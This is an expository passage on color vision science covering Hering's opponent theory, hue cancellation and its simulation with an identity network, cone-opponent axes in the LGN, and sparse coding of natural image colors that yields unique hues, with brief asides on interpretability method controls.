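Random matching would get one color right on average. LAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but the search matched almost none of its colors correctly. A high correlation can therefore hide large differences in individual colors, and this could also be true of the networks that sorted colors into five groups. But the number of correct matches is a strict measure, because matching a color to its nearest neighbor counts as a mistake. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong matches were to nearest neighbors, while LAB's were not.

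This method works only if the distances are irregular enough. It would fail with the four pictures of circles and squares, because we can exchange color and shape without changing any distance. Eight ways of matching the four points to themselves fit perfectly. The method's success with GPT-4 shows that human color differences don't have such a symmetry, at least for these 93 colors. If they did, a person whose colors were systematically swapped could give the same ratings as everyone else.

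The result concerns GPT-4's answers, and Kawakita and colleagues say its internal representation of color could be different. They also averaged the ratings within each group. According to a University of Tokyo press release about the team's related work on people, such group results give no information about differences between individuals.

The experiment partly answers Fodor and Lepore's question. Distances alone are enough to match the colors in one system to those in another, without labels or shared axes. But they can't determine which axes either system uses, because the search would find the same matches if we rotated all 93 points together.

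## Opponent channels and the experiments behind them

Distances between colors don't reveal which axes a visual system uses, but how the colors look to people might. Ewald Hering, who opposed Helmholtz's theory, noticed that some colors look yellowish green or reddish blue, but none looks reddish green or yellowish blue. He concluded that the visual system has one process that can signal red or green but not both at once, a similar one for yellow and blue, and a third for white and black. When one of the two color processes is active and the other is in balance, we see a *unique hue*, such as a yellow with no trace of red or green.

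In the 1950s the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson found a way to turn such observations into curves, which many scientists took to be measurements of the brain's color channels. Simulations have since shown that a system with no opponent channels can produce almost the same curves, and physiologists have found opponent channels that don't match the curves.

### What three receptors leave unexplained

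In the simplest version of the Young–Helmholtz theory, each cone type has its own nerve and produces its own sensation, either red, green or blue. Yellow is an equal mixture of the red and green sensations, and white is a mixture of all three. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, Hurvich and Jameson (1957) accepted that this explains color matching but listed facts it doesn't explain, most of them involving hues that change in pairs. As a light gets brighter, its yellow or blue becomes stronger relative to its red or green. In very small patches, yellow and blue are harder to tell apart than red and green. People with inherited color blindness also lose hues in pairs. If three independent processes each produced one color, we would expect hues to weaken one at a time.

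Their own model has two stages. Three pigments absorb the light, and nerve cells then add and subtract the pigments' signals. If α, β and γ are the amounts that the short-, middle- and long-wavelength pigments absorb, the red–green response is

r − g = *k*(α + γ − 2β)

where *k* is a constant, positive values mean red and negative values mean green. The short-wavelength pigment counts toward red because violet light looks reddish as well as blue. Nobody had yet identified the pigments in the human eye, so Hurvich and Jameson assumed absorption curves that would make the model work. They also noted that the three pigments could be in separate cells or share cells, and that no visual behavior could distinguish these two designs.

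Hering had already suggested such a division. In a passage that *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* quotes, he wrote that both theories could be correct if the three-color theory described excitation and his own described sensation. The two-stage view became standard, and *From pictures to reality* still describes Hurvich and Jameson's experiment as validating Hering's model.

### How hue cancellation works

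The method assumes that yellow and blue are opposite outputs of one process. If so, adding the right amount of blue light to a yellowish light should remove the yellow without making the light look blue, and the amount of blue needed measures how yellow the light was.

The experimenter first finds each observer's unique red, yellow, green and blue, as York University's *Hue Cancellation Method* explains. The experimenter then cancels hues with four fixed lights, which for Hurvich were 475 nm (blue), 500 nm (green), 580 nm (yellow) and 700 nm (red). Jameson's were slightly different.

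Next, the observer looks at a test light of a single wavelength, such as 550 nm, which appears yellowish green. The experimenter adds some of the blue light until the observer reports that the mixture, though still green, is neither yellow nor blue. The experimenter records the energy of the added blue light and goes on to the next wavelength. When the test lights start to look bluish, the experimenter adds the yellow light instead to cancel the blue. The same procedure with the red and green lights measures greenness and redness.

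Plotting these energies against wavelength gives two curves. By convention, yellow and red are positive, and blue and green are negative. The yellow–blue curve crosses zero at the wavelength that looks pure green. The red–green curve crosses zero twice, at pure blue and at pure yellow.

Hurvich and Jameson also used the curves to predict color matches. They assumed that two lights match if they are equally red or green, equally yellow or blue, and equally white. From this they calculated how much light of 460, 530 and 650 nm would match each wavelength, and the results resembled those of real matching experiments. They then worked backward from the CIE's average matching data. By assuming which wavelengths look like unique hues, they obtained opponent curves for an average observer without running a cancellation experiment. So if we already know a person's matching functions, we learn only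 which lights that person sees as unique from the shapes of the two color curves.

### A network that does nothing to its input

*Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo, 2023) examines why some artificial networks had, surprisingly, produced human-like curves in simulated cancellation experiments, although nobody had built opponent channels into them. Either training had given the networks human-like color vision, or the procedure would produce such curves in almost any system.

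Vila-Tomás and colleagues repeated the experiment with an *identity network*, whose three outputs equal its three inputs. The network received a gray reference and a test light confined to a narrow band of wavelengths. A program then adjusted the strengths of Hurvich's four cancelling lights in small steps until the network's response to the mixture was as close as possible to its response to the gray. A negative strength meant adding that light to the gray instead. They did this at 50 wavelengths and combined the four strengths into a red–green curve and a yellow–blue curve.

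All three kinds of input tested gave curves much like the human ones: cone responses, the RGB values of a digital image, and coordinates that were already opponent. The curves had been scaled to fit the human data as well as possible, so the agreement is only in their shapes.

The result depended far more on the choice of cancelling lights. When Vila-Tomás and colleagues moved these lights to other parts of the spectrum, the curves became less human-like, whichever input the network used. The classical lights gave the best fit or came very close.

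### Why the lights determine the curves

Let **r** hold a system's three responses to a test light. Let the columns of a matrix *P* be the step from gray to the red light, the step from gray to the yellow light, and gray itself. If the green and blue lights lie directly opposite the red and yellow ones, finding the cancelling strengths amounts to a change of basis:

**r** = *P***w**, and therefore **w** = *P*⁻¹**r**

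The first two numbers in **w** are the red–green and yellow–blue values. *P* describes the lights, not what the system later does with its responses. As in ordinary color matching, an invertible transformation of the responses doesn't change which lights match, so it doesn't change the curves.

Take an observer that compares L, M and S one at a time and never subtracts one from another. To this observer, a light is gray if its three values are equal. The cancelling lights are red (2, 0, 1), green (0, 2, 1), yellow (2, 2, 0) and blue (0, 0, 2), and each opposite pair adds up to gray. We show the observer a violet light, (1, 1, 4). Then we repeat the experiment with orange (2, 1, 0) and azure (0, 1, 2) instead of yellow and blue:

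| Cancelling lights | What turns the violet light gray | Its red–green value | Red–green value of any light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, yellow, blue | 1.5 units of yellow | 0 | (L − M)/2 |
| Red, green, orange, azure | 2 units of orange and 1 of green | 1 | (L − 2M + S)/3 |

The observer has no opponent red–green channel, but appears to have one in both experiments. This apparent channel changes between experiments, although the red and green lights stay the same, because the weights for one axis of a basis depend on the other axes. With the second set of lights, S counts toward red, as in Hurvich and Jameson's formula.

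The procedure also guarantees that any curve that isn't zero everywhere has both positive and negative parts. White light with equal energy at every wavelength needs no cancelling, so the values on each curve must add up to zero across the spectrum.

### What the human experiment still measures

The identity network has to match gray, while a person only has to remove the yellow or the blue. Vila-Tomás and colleagues consider this difference unimportant because a person could go on to cancel the remaining hue. That is reasonable for the classical lights, which lie close to the unique hues, but the two tasks could give different results with other lights.

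In the table, replacing yellow and blue with orange and azure changed the red–green curve. It wouldn't change a person's curve, because the person measures it by adding only red or green light until the mixture looks neither red nor green. If a person's sense of redness is a weighted sum of cone responses, even a different green light would only stretch the curve. The human curves therefore show which lights look balanced to the observer. Vila-Tomás and colleagues likewise say they don't regard the unique hues as a by-product of the cancelling lights.

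But we can't infer from the curves that the brain has a channel for each pair. A brain that kept L, M and S separate and worked out the balance only when asked for a judgment would produce the same curves. The experiment can locate the unique hues and test whether hues add up in mixtures as the theory requires. Other experiments have found that they do so only approximately.

### Evidence for cone-opponent axes

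In 1982 John Krauskopf, David Williams and David Heeley looked for color channels without asking anyone to name a color. Observers watched a field whose color changed back and forth along one direction in color space at constant luminance, which should make any channel that responds to that direction less sensitive. The researchers then measured the smallest color change observers could detect in each of several directions.

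*Higher Order Color Mechanisms* (Krauskopf, Williams and colleagues, 1986) summarizes the results. After the field varied only in L and M, observers became less sensitive to every color change except those that affected only S. After it varied only in S, they became less sensitive to every change except those that affected only L and M. After it varied in any other direction, they became less sensitive to changes in all directions.

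This pattern suggests that the channels are tuned to particular axes. If they had been tuned to directions halfway between these two, a field that varied only in S would have adapted both channels and reduced sensitivity to every test color. The argument resembles the one about von Kries's gains, which are separate in only one basis. Krauskopf and his coauthors called the two directions, together with luminance, the *cardinal directions* of color space.

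Recordings from single cells soon revealed the same axes. In *Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque*, Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie (1984) recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the cortex. A cell that adds and subtracts cone signals responds identically to certain different lights. For example, a cell that computes L − M doesn't respond to a change of light that raises L and M by the same amount. The set of lights that can be exchanged without changing the cell's response shows how the cell weights the cones.

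Each cell responded best to changes in one direction of color space and not at all to changes at right angles to it. At angles in between, the response generally followed the cosine of the angle, so a change 60 degrees from the best direction produced half the maximum response. We would expect this from a weighted sum. The color-opponent cells fell into two main classes, one that contrasted L with M and one that contrasted S with L and M together.

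Hue cancellation and these recordings both involve finding a balance point, but in the recordings the cell determines which lights balance. The experimenters could vary the light in any direction, so the cells' preferred directions could have been spread evenly around the color circle. They fell into two groups instead, so the grouping is a discovery about the LGN.

### More than two channels

The two cardinal axes don't account for all of the adaptation results. Krauskopf and colleagues worked out what should happen if only two channels existed. Suppose the L–M direction is 0 degrees and the S direction is 90 degrees, with units chosen so that a field varying at 45 degrees tires both channels equally. A field varying at 30 degrees should tire the L–M channel more, so observers should lose the most sensitivity at 0 degrees. Once the field's direction passes 45 degrees, the largest loss should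 jump to 90 degrees.

In the 1982 data, the largest loss instead followed the field's direction around the circle. This held for both observers whose data Krauskopf and colleagues reanalyzed, even where the effect was small. In a new experiment, the background changed color abruptly, and observers had to detect a flash 200 milliseconds later. A step toward greenish yellow made one observer about six times less sensitive to purplish flashes and the other about four times. The largest losses again followed the direction of the step. Krauskopf and colleagues concluded that a later stage of vision probably has further channels tuned to intermediate directions. In the original data, the loss was still most selective along the cardinal axes, so the two kinds of channel can coexist.

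Recordings from the cortex support this conclusion. *The Verriest Lecture* (Webster, 2020), a review, reports that cortical cells prefer a much broader range of color directions than LGN cells do. Michael Webster and John Mollon also found that adapting to any color axis changes how colors look along that axis. Two channels that changed their tuning might produce this effect, but they would not explain the variety among cortical cells.

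Hering explained a unique hue as the activity of one process while the other is in balance. But if many overlapping channels cover the color circle, no light can activate just one of them. The brain might represent hue the way it represents the tilt of a line, through the pattern of activity across many cells, each with its own preferred angle. Researchers don't think the brain encodes only vertical and horizontal and mixes all other tilts from those two.

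### Why the cone-opponent axes aren't the unique hues

Researchers often call the L–M axis "red–green" and the S axis "blue–yellow", but neither name is accurate. Webster describes the L–M axis as running from red to blue-green and the S axis from purple to yellow-green. Unique blue and unique yellow lie roughly midway between the two axes. Three of the four ends fall near boundaries between hues, whereas we might expect the ends to be pure colors if the LGN cells were Hering's processes.

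The same mismatch appears with violet light. In the 1960s, Russell De Valois and colleagues recorded from LGN cells and found that the cells' responses did not change sign at wavelengths shorter than unique blue. If these cells determined hue, such lights would look greenish blue, but people see them as reddish blue. Hurvich and Jameson's formula predicts the reddish appearance only because it includes a contribution from the short-wavelength pigment to red, which an L–M cell lacks.

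Differences between people are a further problem. Suppose one process that adds and subtracts cone signals determines whether a color looks reddish or greenish. At a given luminance, the colors that look neither reddish nor greenish then lie on a line from yellow through white to blue. Rotating this line moves both ends in the same direction around the color circle, so someone whose unique yellow is slightly greener than average should have a unique blue that is slightly closer to violet. According to Webster, however, people's unique hues vary independently of one another. They also vary more from person to person than the cardinal axes do.

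*Color opponency* (Smithson, 2017) summarizes a tutorial by the psychophysicist Steven Shevell and the physiologist Paul Martin. It explains that psychophysicists measure how lights relate to the colors people see, while physiologists measure how lights relate to the responses of cells. Both groups find opponency and call it red–green or blue–yellow, but the shared names hide the fact that their axes are different.

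### Whether Hering's theory survives

In *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022) reported evidence against the theory. In 2023 they rejected both of its parts: that people can fully describe any color by how reddish or greenish, bluish or yellowish, and blackish or whitish it looks, and that three innate brain mechanisms produce these qualities. In their alternative, cone-opponent cells encode color efficiently while preserving fine spatial detail, and color categories depend on what people need colors for.

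The case against brain mechanisms with Hering's axes is strong for the retina and the LGN, where the cells have different axes. It is weaker for the cortex, because later cells could recombine cone-opponent signals into Hering's axes. Webster discusses this possibility and also suggests that a small, easily overlooked pathway from the retina might carry hue while the main opponent pathways do other jobs, such as separating objects from their background. However, he sees little sign that two channels reappear later in the cortex.

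The psychological claim is harder to test, partly because experimenters usually offer people only Hering's four color words. In 2014 Jenny Bosten and colleagues showed that people can also describe hues using other colors as primaries. Webster notes that unique hues don't stand out from other hues in many tasks, though he mentions some "tantalizing exceptions". Afterimages were once part of the case for Hering, since Hurvich and Jameson explained them as the rebound of an opponent process. But the afterimage of red is bluish green rather than pure green, and *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* argues that afterimages aren't opponent at all.

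A brain-imaging experiment offers Hering's defenders limited support. In *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed ten people spirals in eight hues: each person's own unique red, yellow, green and blue, and the four mixtures between them. In each block of trials, participants rated how much of one hue, such as redness, they saw in each spiral. In and around hV4, a color-sensitive area of the visual cortex, similar hues produced similar activity whichever hue participants were rating. Patterns like those in Hering's theory appeared in frontal and parietal areas, which did not respond selectively to color when participants were just looking.

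The Hering-like patterns depended on both the hue and the rating task, so they could reflect how people answer questions about redness and yellowness. We can't infer from them that the brain stores color in those terms. Participants who rated how much orange or purple they saw might show patterns organized around those colors. Ambati and colleagues write that nobody has found hard-wired processes in the cortex that correspond to Hering's.

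### Color-opponent units in image networks

Image networks learn from RGB pixel values, so they can't inherit opponent wiring from a retina. If opponent units appear in them, the cause must be the images, the task or the network's design.

In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) studied AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects using more than 1.2 million images. The color-sensitive units in its first layer responded linearly and were broadly tuned to two directions in color space, much like cells in the thalamus. Like the cardinal directions, these two directions were decorrelated, which makes them an efficient way to encode color. The early layers also kept color and brightness partly separate. In higher layers, units responded less to color on average.

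In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) built a rough model of the visual system in which a two-layer "retina" fed a deeper network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. Most layers had 32 channels, but in some networks the retina's output had fewer, to mimic the limited capacity of the optic nerve. They trained ten networks for each design.

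A unit counted as opponent if plain patches of some hues raised its response above its response to a blank image and patches of other hues lowered it below that baseline. As the bottleneck narrowed, opponent units became more common in the retina's second layer and less common in the next layer. When the bottleneck had only one channel, nearly all units in the retina's second layer were opponent.

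Harris and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled color channels, so that color no longer carried useful information. Color opponency disappeared, though units still responded in opposite ways to different parts of black-and-white stripes. The test for opponency therefore doesn't find it in every network. When they trained networks on images in CIELAB coordinates instead of RGB, the proportion of units that were opponent for both color and space was almost the same. The units therefore probably learned opponency from the colors in the images.

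Which colors the units preferred is less certain. Harris and colleagues report that red–green opponency was the most common type in the retina's second layer, and that the presence of cyan and magenta fits the theory of complementary colors. They took their patches from a standard computer color wheel at full saturation, which runs in straight lines between six RGB colors:

| Color | R, G, B | Response with weights 1, −0.6, −0.2 |
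|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | −0.6 |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | −0.8 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | −0.2 |
| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 |

The last column gives the responses of a unit that multiplies R, G and B by fixed weights and adds the results. The response changes at a constant rate between neighboring colors, so its highest and lowest values always occur at two of the six colors. These two colors must be complementary, here red and cyan, because the responses to a color and its complement add up to the response to white. The color wheel would therefore make any such unit appear to prefer complementary colors. The units in the retina's second layer are not exactly linear because they come after a ReLU, but the choice of patches could still account for much of the cyan and magenta.

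### Checking whether a method supplies its own axes

To find out where a set of axes comes from, we can change the probes and the system separately. Axes that belong to the system should move when we change the system and stay fixed when we change the probes. In the simulations of hue cancellation, the curves instead changed with the cancelling lights and hardly changed when the network used different coordinates.

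Some common interpretability methods have the same weakness. To find a direction for formality in a language model, a researcher might average the activation vectors of formal sentences and subtract the average for informal ones. Suppose we apply this method to an "identity network" for text, whose activation vector just lists how often each word occurs in a sentence. We would again get a direction that separates the two groups, because formal and informal sentences use different words. The network has computed nothing, so the distinction comes from the researcher's choice of sentences.

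One control is to run the method on the raw input and on an untrained network of the same design. If it works equally well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence that training produced the axis. A second control is to replace the formal and informal sentences with sentences that differ in another property, such as politeness or age. If every contrast yields an equally good direction, the method can read many properties from the vector but gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

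A method that fails these checks can still return a correct axis. Hurvich and Jameson chose their lights to suit the unique hues, which people do report, and the curves reflect that choice. Evidence that the system uses an axis has to come from an experiment that could have had a different result, such as the LGN recordings. For a network, a researcher could change the activations by the same amount in many directions, including random ones, and measure how later layers respond. If the directions with distinctive effects cluster around a few axes that the researcher didn't assume in advance, that is evidence that the network uses those axes.

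## How the statistics of color can pick out axes

Besides probing a visual system with lights, researchers can look for color axes by checking whether the colors it encounters are distributed differently along some directions than others. Which directions stand out depends on what we measure about the distribution. One reasonable criterion leads to the cone-opponent axes, while another, applied to the same kind of cone signals, leads to directions close to Hering's unique hues.

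### Why correlations leave the rotation open

Two signals are *uncorrelated* if their product averages to zero after we subtract each signal's mean. L and M responses to natural scenes are strongly correlated, because a bright surface excites both cone types. We can remove such correlations with a linear transformation and then rescale each new coordinate to have a variance (average squared value) of 1. Statisticians call this *whitening*. If **z** is a whitened vector, the average of **zz**ᵀ is the identity matrix *I*. For any rotation *Q*,

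average of (*Q***z**)(*Q***z**)ᵀ = *QIQ*ᵀ = *I*

The rotated data are therefore just as white. Hyvärinen (2013) concludes in *Independent component analysis* that the lack of correlation can't determine a unique set of axes.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) gets a unique answer by ranking directions by variance and keeping them at right angles. Both rules depend on the units. Suppose the L and M signals each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The principal components are proportional to L + M and L − M. If we record M in units half as large, so its values double, the components become L + 4.6M and L − 0.87M in the original units. The two components in each pair are uncorrelated. If we whiten the data first, PCA cannot rank the directions, because the variance is the same in all of them.

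### How non-Gaussian data break the tie

Uncorrelated signals can still carry information about each other. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give an example with four equally likely points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes whether the two coordinates are independent, but not their variances or correlation:

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
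| Points | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Variance of each coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| What the first coordinate tells us about the second | If the first is 1, the second must be 0 | Nothing |
| Kurtosis of each coordinate | 2 | 1 |

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) searches for axes like those in the last column. It assumes the data are mixtures **x** = *A***s** of independent hidden signals **s**, as when two microphones each pick up two people talking. According to Hyvärinen, we can recover the signals without knowing *A* if they are independent and not Gaussian, and if *A* is square and invertible. Even then, we can't determine the signals' order, signs or scales.

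The method works because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves. After whitening, we can therefore rotate the axes until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. Kurtosis is one way to measure this. Here we calculate it over many inputs along one direction, whereas the outlier tests on transformers calculated it over the coordinates of one vector. If two independent signals with a variance of 1 have excess kurtosis *k*₁ and *k*₂, the excess kurtosis along a direction at angle θ is

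*k*(θ) = *k*₁ cos⁴θ + *k*₂ sin⁴θ

If both signals have an excess kurtosis of 3, the excess kurtosis is 3 along either signal's axis and 1.5 halfway between them. It is zero at every angle if both signals are Gaussian. A whitened Gaussian cloud is round, so no amount of data would reveal the original axes.

### Principal components of cone signals

In 1983 Buchsbaum and Gottschalk looked for perpendicular axes that would decorrelate cone signals. Using model stimuli instead of photographs, they obtained a channel resembling luminance and two opponent channels, red–green and blue–yellow.

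Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, tested the idea on real scenes. They photographed 12 scenes around Baltimore and Brisbane, mostly of foliage, at 43 wavelengths each, and calculated the cone responses at 196,608 pixels. They then took logarithms and subtracted each cone type's average over the image, which resembles von Kries adaptation. The principal components were almost exactly simple sums and differences:

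| Principal component | Standard deviation in log units |
|---|---|
| (L + M + S)/√3 | 0.353 |
| (L + M − 2S)/√6 | 0.0732 |
| (L − M)/√2 | 0.00745 |

The first axis mainly reflects changes in the amount of light, and the other two contrast the same cones that opponent cells in the LGN do. The smallest standard deviation corresponds to fluctuations of only about 1.7 percent.

The pattern also held for patches of three by three pixels. Each patch has 27 cone responses and therefore 27 principal components. These could have mixed the color axes in any way, but nearly all of each component's variance lay along just one of the three axes, and none of them showed purple or orange.

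The overlap between the cones' sensitivities explains part of this result. Ruderman and colleagues also calculated the components for an artificial world in which the light's energy fluctuates independently at each wavelength. They again found one sum and two contrasts, although the first two components now had nearly equal standard deviations. The L − M axis is simple to explain, because L − M is a principal component whenever L and M vary by the same amount and are equally correlated with S, no matter how strong those correlations are.

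Ruderman and colleagues warn that their axes depend crucially on giving the three logarithmic signals the same scale. People need a larger percentage change in the light reaching S cones to notice it, so one could argue for compressing the S axis, which would change the components. The researchers required the axes to be at right angles because distances in logarithmic space represent percentage changes in the light that cones absorb. Without a reason to require right angles, they write, decorrelation has "a continuum of solutions". They don't claim that any stage of vision performs this calculation. The evidence that LGN cells use cone-opponent axes comes from recordings, and the image statistics offer a possible reason for those axes.

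### The shape of natural color

In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), Belsten, Frady and Olshausen looked for structure that PCA can't detect. They combined five collections of calibrated images from Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia, including the 12 scenes from 1998. After they removed images with man-made objects, whose colors people may have chosen, they had 503 images with more than 225 million pixels in total.

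For most of the images, they converted the light *v* that a cone absorbs into a response *r* that levels off in bright light:

*r* = 1 − exp(−*v*/⟨*v*⟩)

Here ⟨*v*⟩ is the average for that cone type in that image. They then applied PCA, which gave nearly the same axes as in 1998, and rescaled each axis to a variance of 1. In the whitened data, any direction that still stands out must do so for a reason other than its variance. The excess kurtosis differed greatly between the three axes:

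| Images | L + M + S | 2S − (L + M) | L − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five collections | −0.60 | 4.30 | 27.03 |
| The 12 scenes from 1998 | −0.36 | 1.49 | 4.31 |
| Range over the other four collections | −0.88 to −0.52 | 2.80 to 6.66 | 20.44 to 27.04 |

Most pixels are close to gray, but vivid colors occur more often than they would in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. The tails are also lopsided, with reds extending further than the colors opposite them. In the plane of the two opponent axes, the heaviest tails point toward red and yellow-green, not along the L, M or S directions. Belsten and colleagues suggest that fruit, leaves and sky produce the tails, since each tends to have a uniform, fairly vivid color, but they haven't tested this.

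The size of the tails depends on the sample and the processing. Ruderman and colleagues described their logarithmic data as nearly Gaussian. Even with the new processing, their 12 scenes have much lighter tails along L − M than the other collections. Belsten and colleagues note that tens of thousands of pixels are too few to measure such rare colors accurately.

### Sparse coding

ICA in its basic form finds at most as many axes as the data have dimensions. *Sparse coding* allows more. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used it to explain how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to natural images, and considered overcomplete codes. In the color model, each whitened color **x** is approximately a weighted sum of *m* vectors **a**ᵢ, all of length 1. The model chooses the weights *s*ᵢ, which can't be negative, by minimizing

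*E* = ½‖**x** − Σ **a**ᵢ*s*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *s*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activity, and λ determines how much it counts. If the weighted vectors are laid end to end from gray to the color, Σ *s*ᵢ is the length of the path. Training alternates between finding the best weights for each color and making small changes to the vectors that lower *E* on average. The vectors have to keep a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the weights smaller.

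Sparse coding can select different axes than independence does. In the four-point example, the absolute values of each point's coordinates add up to 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the turned ones, so sparse coding favors the original axes, even though the coordinates on them are dependent.

When the whitened data are rotated, the best vectors rotate with them and *E* stays the same. The model's preferred directions therefore come from the distribution of colors, whereas outlier coordinates in a transformer depend on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights. Stretching the data does change the result, because it changes the lengths and errors in *E*.

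### What each number of vectors finds

Belsten and colleagues trained models with four to eight vectors. Four is the minimum, because three vectors with non-negative weights can't reach every direction in a three-dimensional space.

| Number of vectors | Directions |
|---|---|
| 4 | Red, yellow-green, bluish black, bluish white |
| 5 | Red, yellow-green, blue, black, white |
| 6 | Red, yellow, green, blue, black, white |
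| 7 | Red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue or purple |
| 8 | Red, yellow, green, blue, black, white, brown, violet |

With four vectors, blue has no vector of its own, so the black and white vectors tilt toward it. A fifth vector represents blue, and a sixth separates green from yellow. The four hues in the six-vector model match Hering's unique hues, although the objective doesn't refer to how colors look.

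Belsten and colleagues compared the six-vector solution with two alternatives that also included black and white. One used the four ends of the cone-opponent axes, and the other used teal, lime, orange and purple. The learned vectors gave a smaller error and less total activity at every value of λ they tried. They then rotated the hue vectors of each basis around the gray axis in small steps. The unrotated learned basis had the lowest *E*.

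This comparison shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence for the unique hues in particular. We would expect other vectors to do worse, because the learned vectors were trained to minimize *E* on these colors. The surprising result is the position of the learned vectors after training.

The model also reproduces a finding that wasn't used to match its vectors to hue names. Russell De Valois and colleagues asked people to describe lights from around the color circle, and found that they used "red" and "blue" over wider ranges than "green" and "yellow". The model's red and blue weights are also active over wider ranges. Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, report the related finding that hue changes more rapidly with angle around yellowish directions. They take this as a sign that the brain transforms cone-opponent signals at a later stage.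 Sparse coding is one candidate for that transformation.

### Why opposite hues exclude each other

In the six-vector model, red and green are almost never active together, nor are blue and yellow or black and white. But the vectors in each hue pair don't point in exactly opposite directions.

Here is a simplified case in the plane of hues, with red at 0 degrees, blue at 120, green at 210 and yellow at 270. Take a light at (0.3, −1). One way to calculate a response is to project the light onto each vector and replace negative results with zero, as a ReLU layer would. Sparse inference gives a different answer (ignoring the small reduction caused by λ):

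| Vector | Direction | Projection, then ReLU | Sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blue | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Yellow | (0, −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under projection, the light counts as both reddish and greenish. Sparse inference represents it as yellow plus a little red, a path of length 1.3. A combination of red and green could also produce it, but the two partly cancel, so the path would be about 4 long.

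Belsten and colleagues find the weights with a procedure that a network of neurons could run. Each unit starts with the input's projection onto its vector, subtracts every other active unit's weight multiplied by the dot product of the two vectors, and sets the result to zero if it is below the threshold λ. Units therefore inhibit each other when their vectors point in similar directions and excite each other when their vectors point away from each other. Green, for example, starts at 0.24. Yellow contributes −0.50 × 1.00 = −0.50 and red contributes +0.87 × 0.30 = +0.26, so the total is 0. Although red raises green's input, the penalty keeps red and green from being active together, because another combination with a smaller total weight can always produce the same color.

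Geometry explains much of this exclusivity. In a plane, the shortest path always uses one vector or two neighboring ones. If four hues surround gray with less than half a turn between neighbors, non-neighboring hues can never be active together, which gives two exclusive pairs. Adding white above the plane and black below it gives a third. Teal, lime, orange and purple would also form two exclusive pairs, orange with teal and lime with purple, so exclusivity doesn't single out Hering's hues. The model learned from the data to use four hues plus black and white, and where to put the hues. Belsten and colleagues point out that six vectors could have been arranged differently, for example as three hues, white, black and brown, in which case white would exclude both black and brown.

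Interpreted as a probability model, the penalty also implies that the weights are independent. The exclusivity contradicts this, because green is inactive whenever red is active. Belsten and colleagues suggest building this dependence into later models.

### What the match with unique hues depends on

The case for unique hues is strongest with six vectors, but the objective does not favor six over a larger number. A larger model can leave its extra vectors unused, so adding vectors never raises the lowest possible *E*. Belsten and colleagues prefer six because it is the only size they tried whose weights form three exclusive pairs, which gives a three-dimensional space with red–green, blue–yellow and black–white axes. The four-vector model has no such pairs, the five-vector model has only the black–white pair, and in the seven-vector model white excludes two dark colors.

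This is a reason to choose six if we want to explain Hering's description of color, but it uses that description to choose the model meant to explain it. A better argument is that red, yellow, green and blue stay nearly in place with seven and eight vectors, so they don't depend on choosing exactly six. We would still want to see how long they last as the number grows. Choosing a dictionary's size is also a problem for language models, where it is much harder to check the result against anything a person can report.

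The ban on negative weights also matters. If weights could be negative, each vector would represent both ends of a line through gray. A single red–green vector would then force red and green to be exactly opposite, which the unique hues generally aren't in the cone-opponent plane. Belsten and colleagues justify the ban by the lopsided tails, because a heavy tail on one side of gray needs its own vector. This argument from the data is reasonable, but the ban remains an assumption about the code.

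The rescaling is a further assumption. Before rescaling, the variance in brightness is more than ten times the variance along the S axis, and the variance along L − M is smaller still. Without it, the error term would mostly reflect brightness. Belsten and colleagues argue that neurons adjust their gain to use their full range of responses, and that people are more sensitive to changes in color than in luminance. That supports amplifying color signals, but it doesn't show that the brain makes the variances exactly equal. Different scales would change the angles between colors and could move the vectors.

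The model also treats every pixel separately, while the visual system encodes color together with shape. Earlier studies that applied ICA or similar methods to patches of color images did not obtain the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues suspect that these studies missed the hues because they mixed spatial and color structure. An earlier study reported that clusters of natural colors match common color names, but it used far fewer pixels, and later studies had trouble replicating the result. The agreement across five image collections is therefore encouraging, although photographers chose the scenes.

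Nobody has shown that the brain uses these six directions. Belsten and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent the weights in large groups of neurons instead of single cells. This would explain why the search for cells tuned to the unique hues has been mostly inconclusive, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. As a behavioral test, they predict that if the visual system has learned how common different colors are, people who see a color unclearly should misjudge it as closer to a more common one. Such a bias would show that the distribution of colors influences perception, but not that the brain divides it into six parts.

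Philipona and O'Regan proposed a rival explanation, in which the unique hues correspond to surfaces whose effect on the cones changes in an unusually simple way when the lighting changes. Belsten and colleagues think the heavy tails might be related to this property. If so, two different criteria would lead to the same hues, which would be better evidence than either alone.

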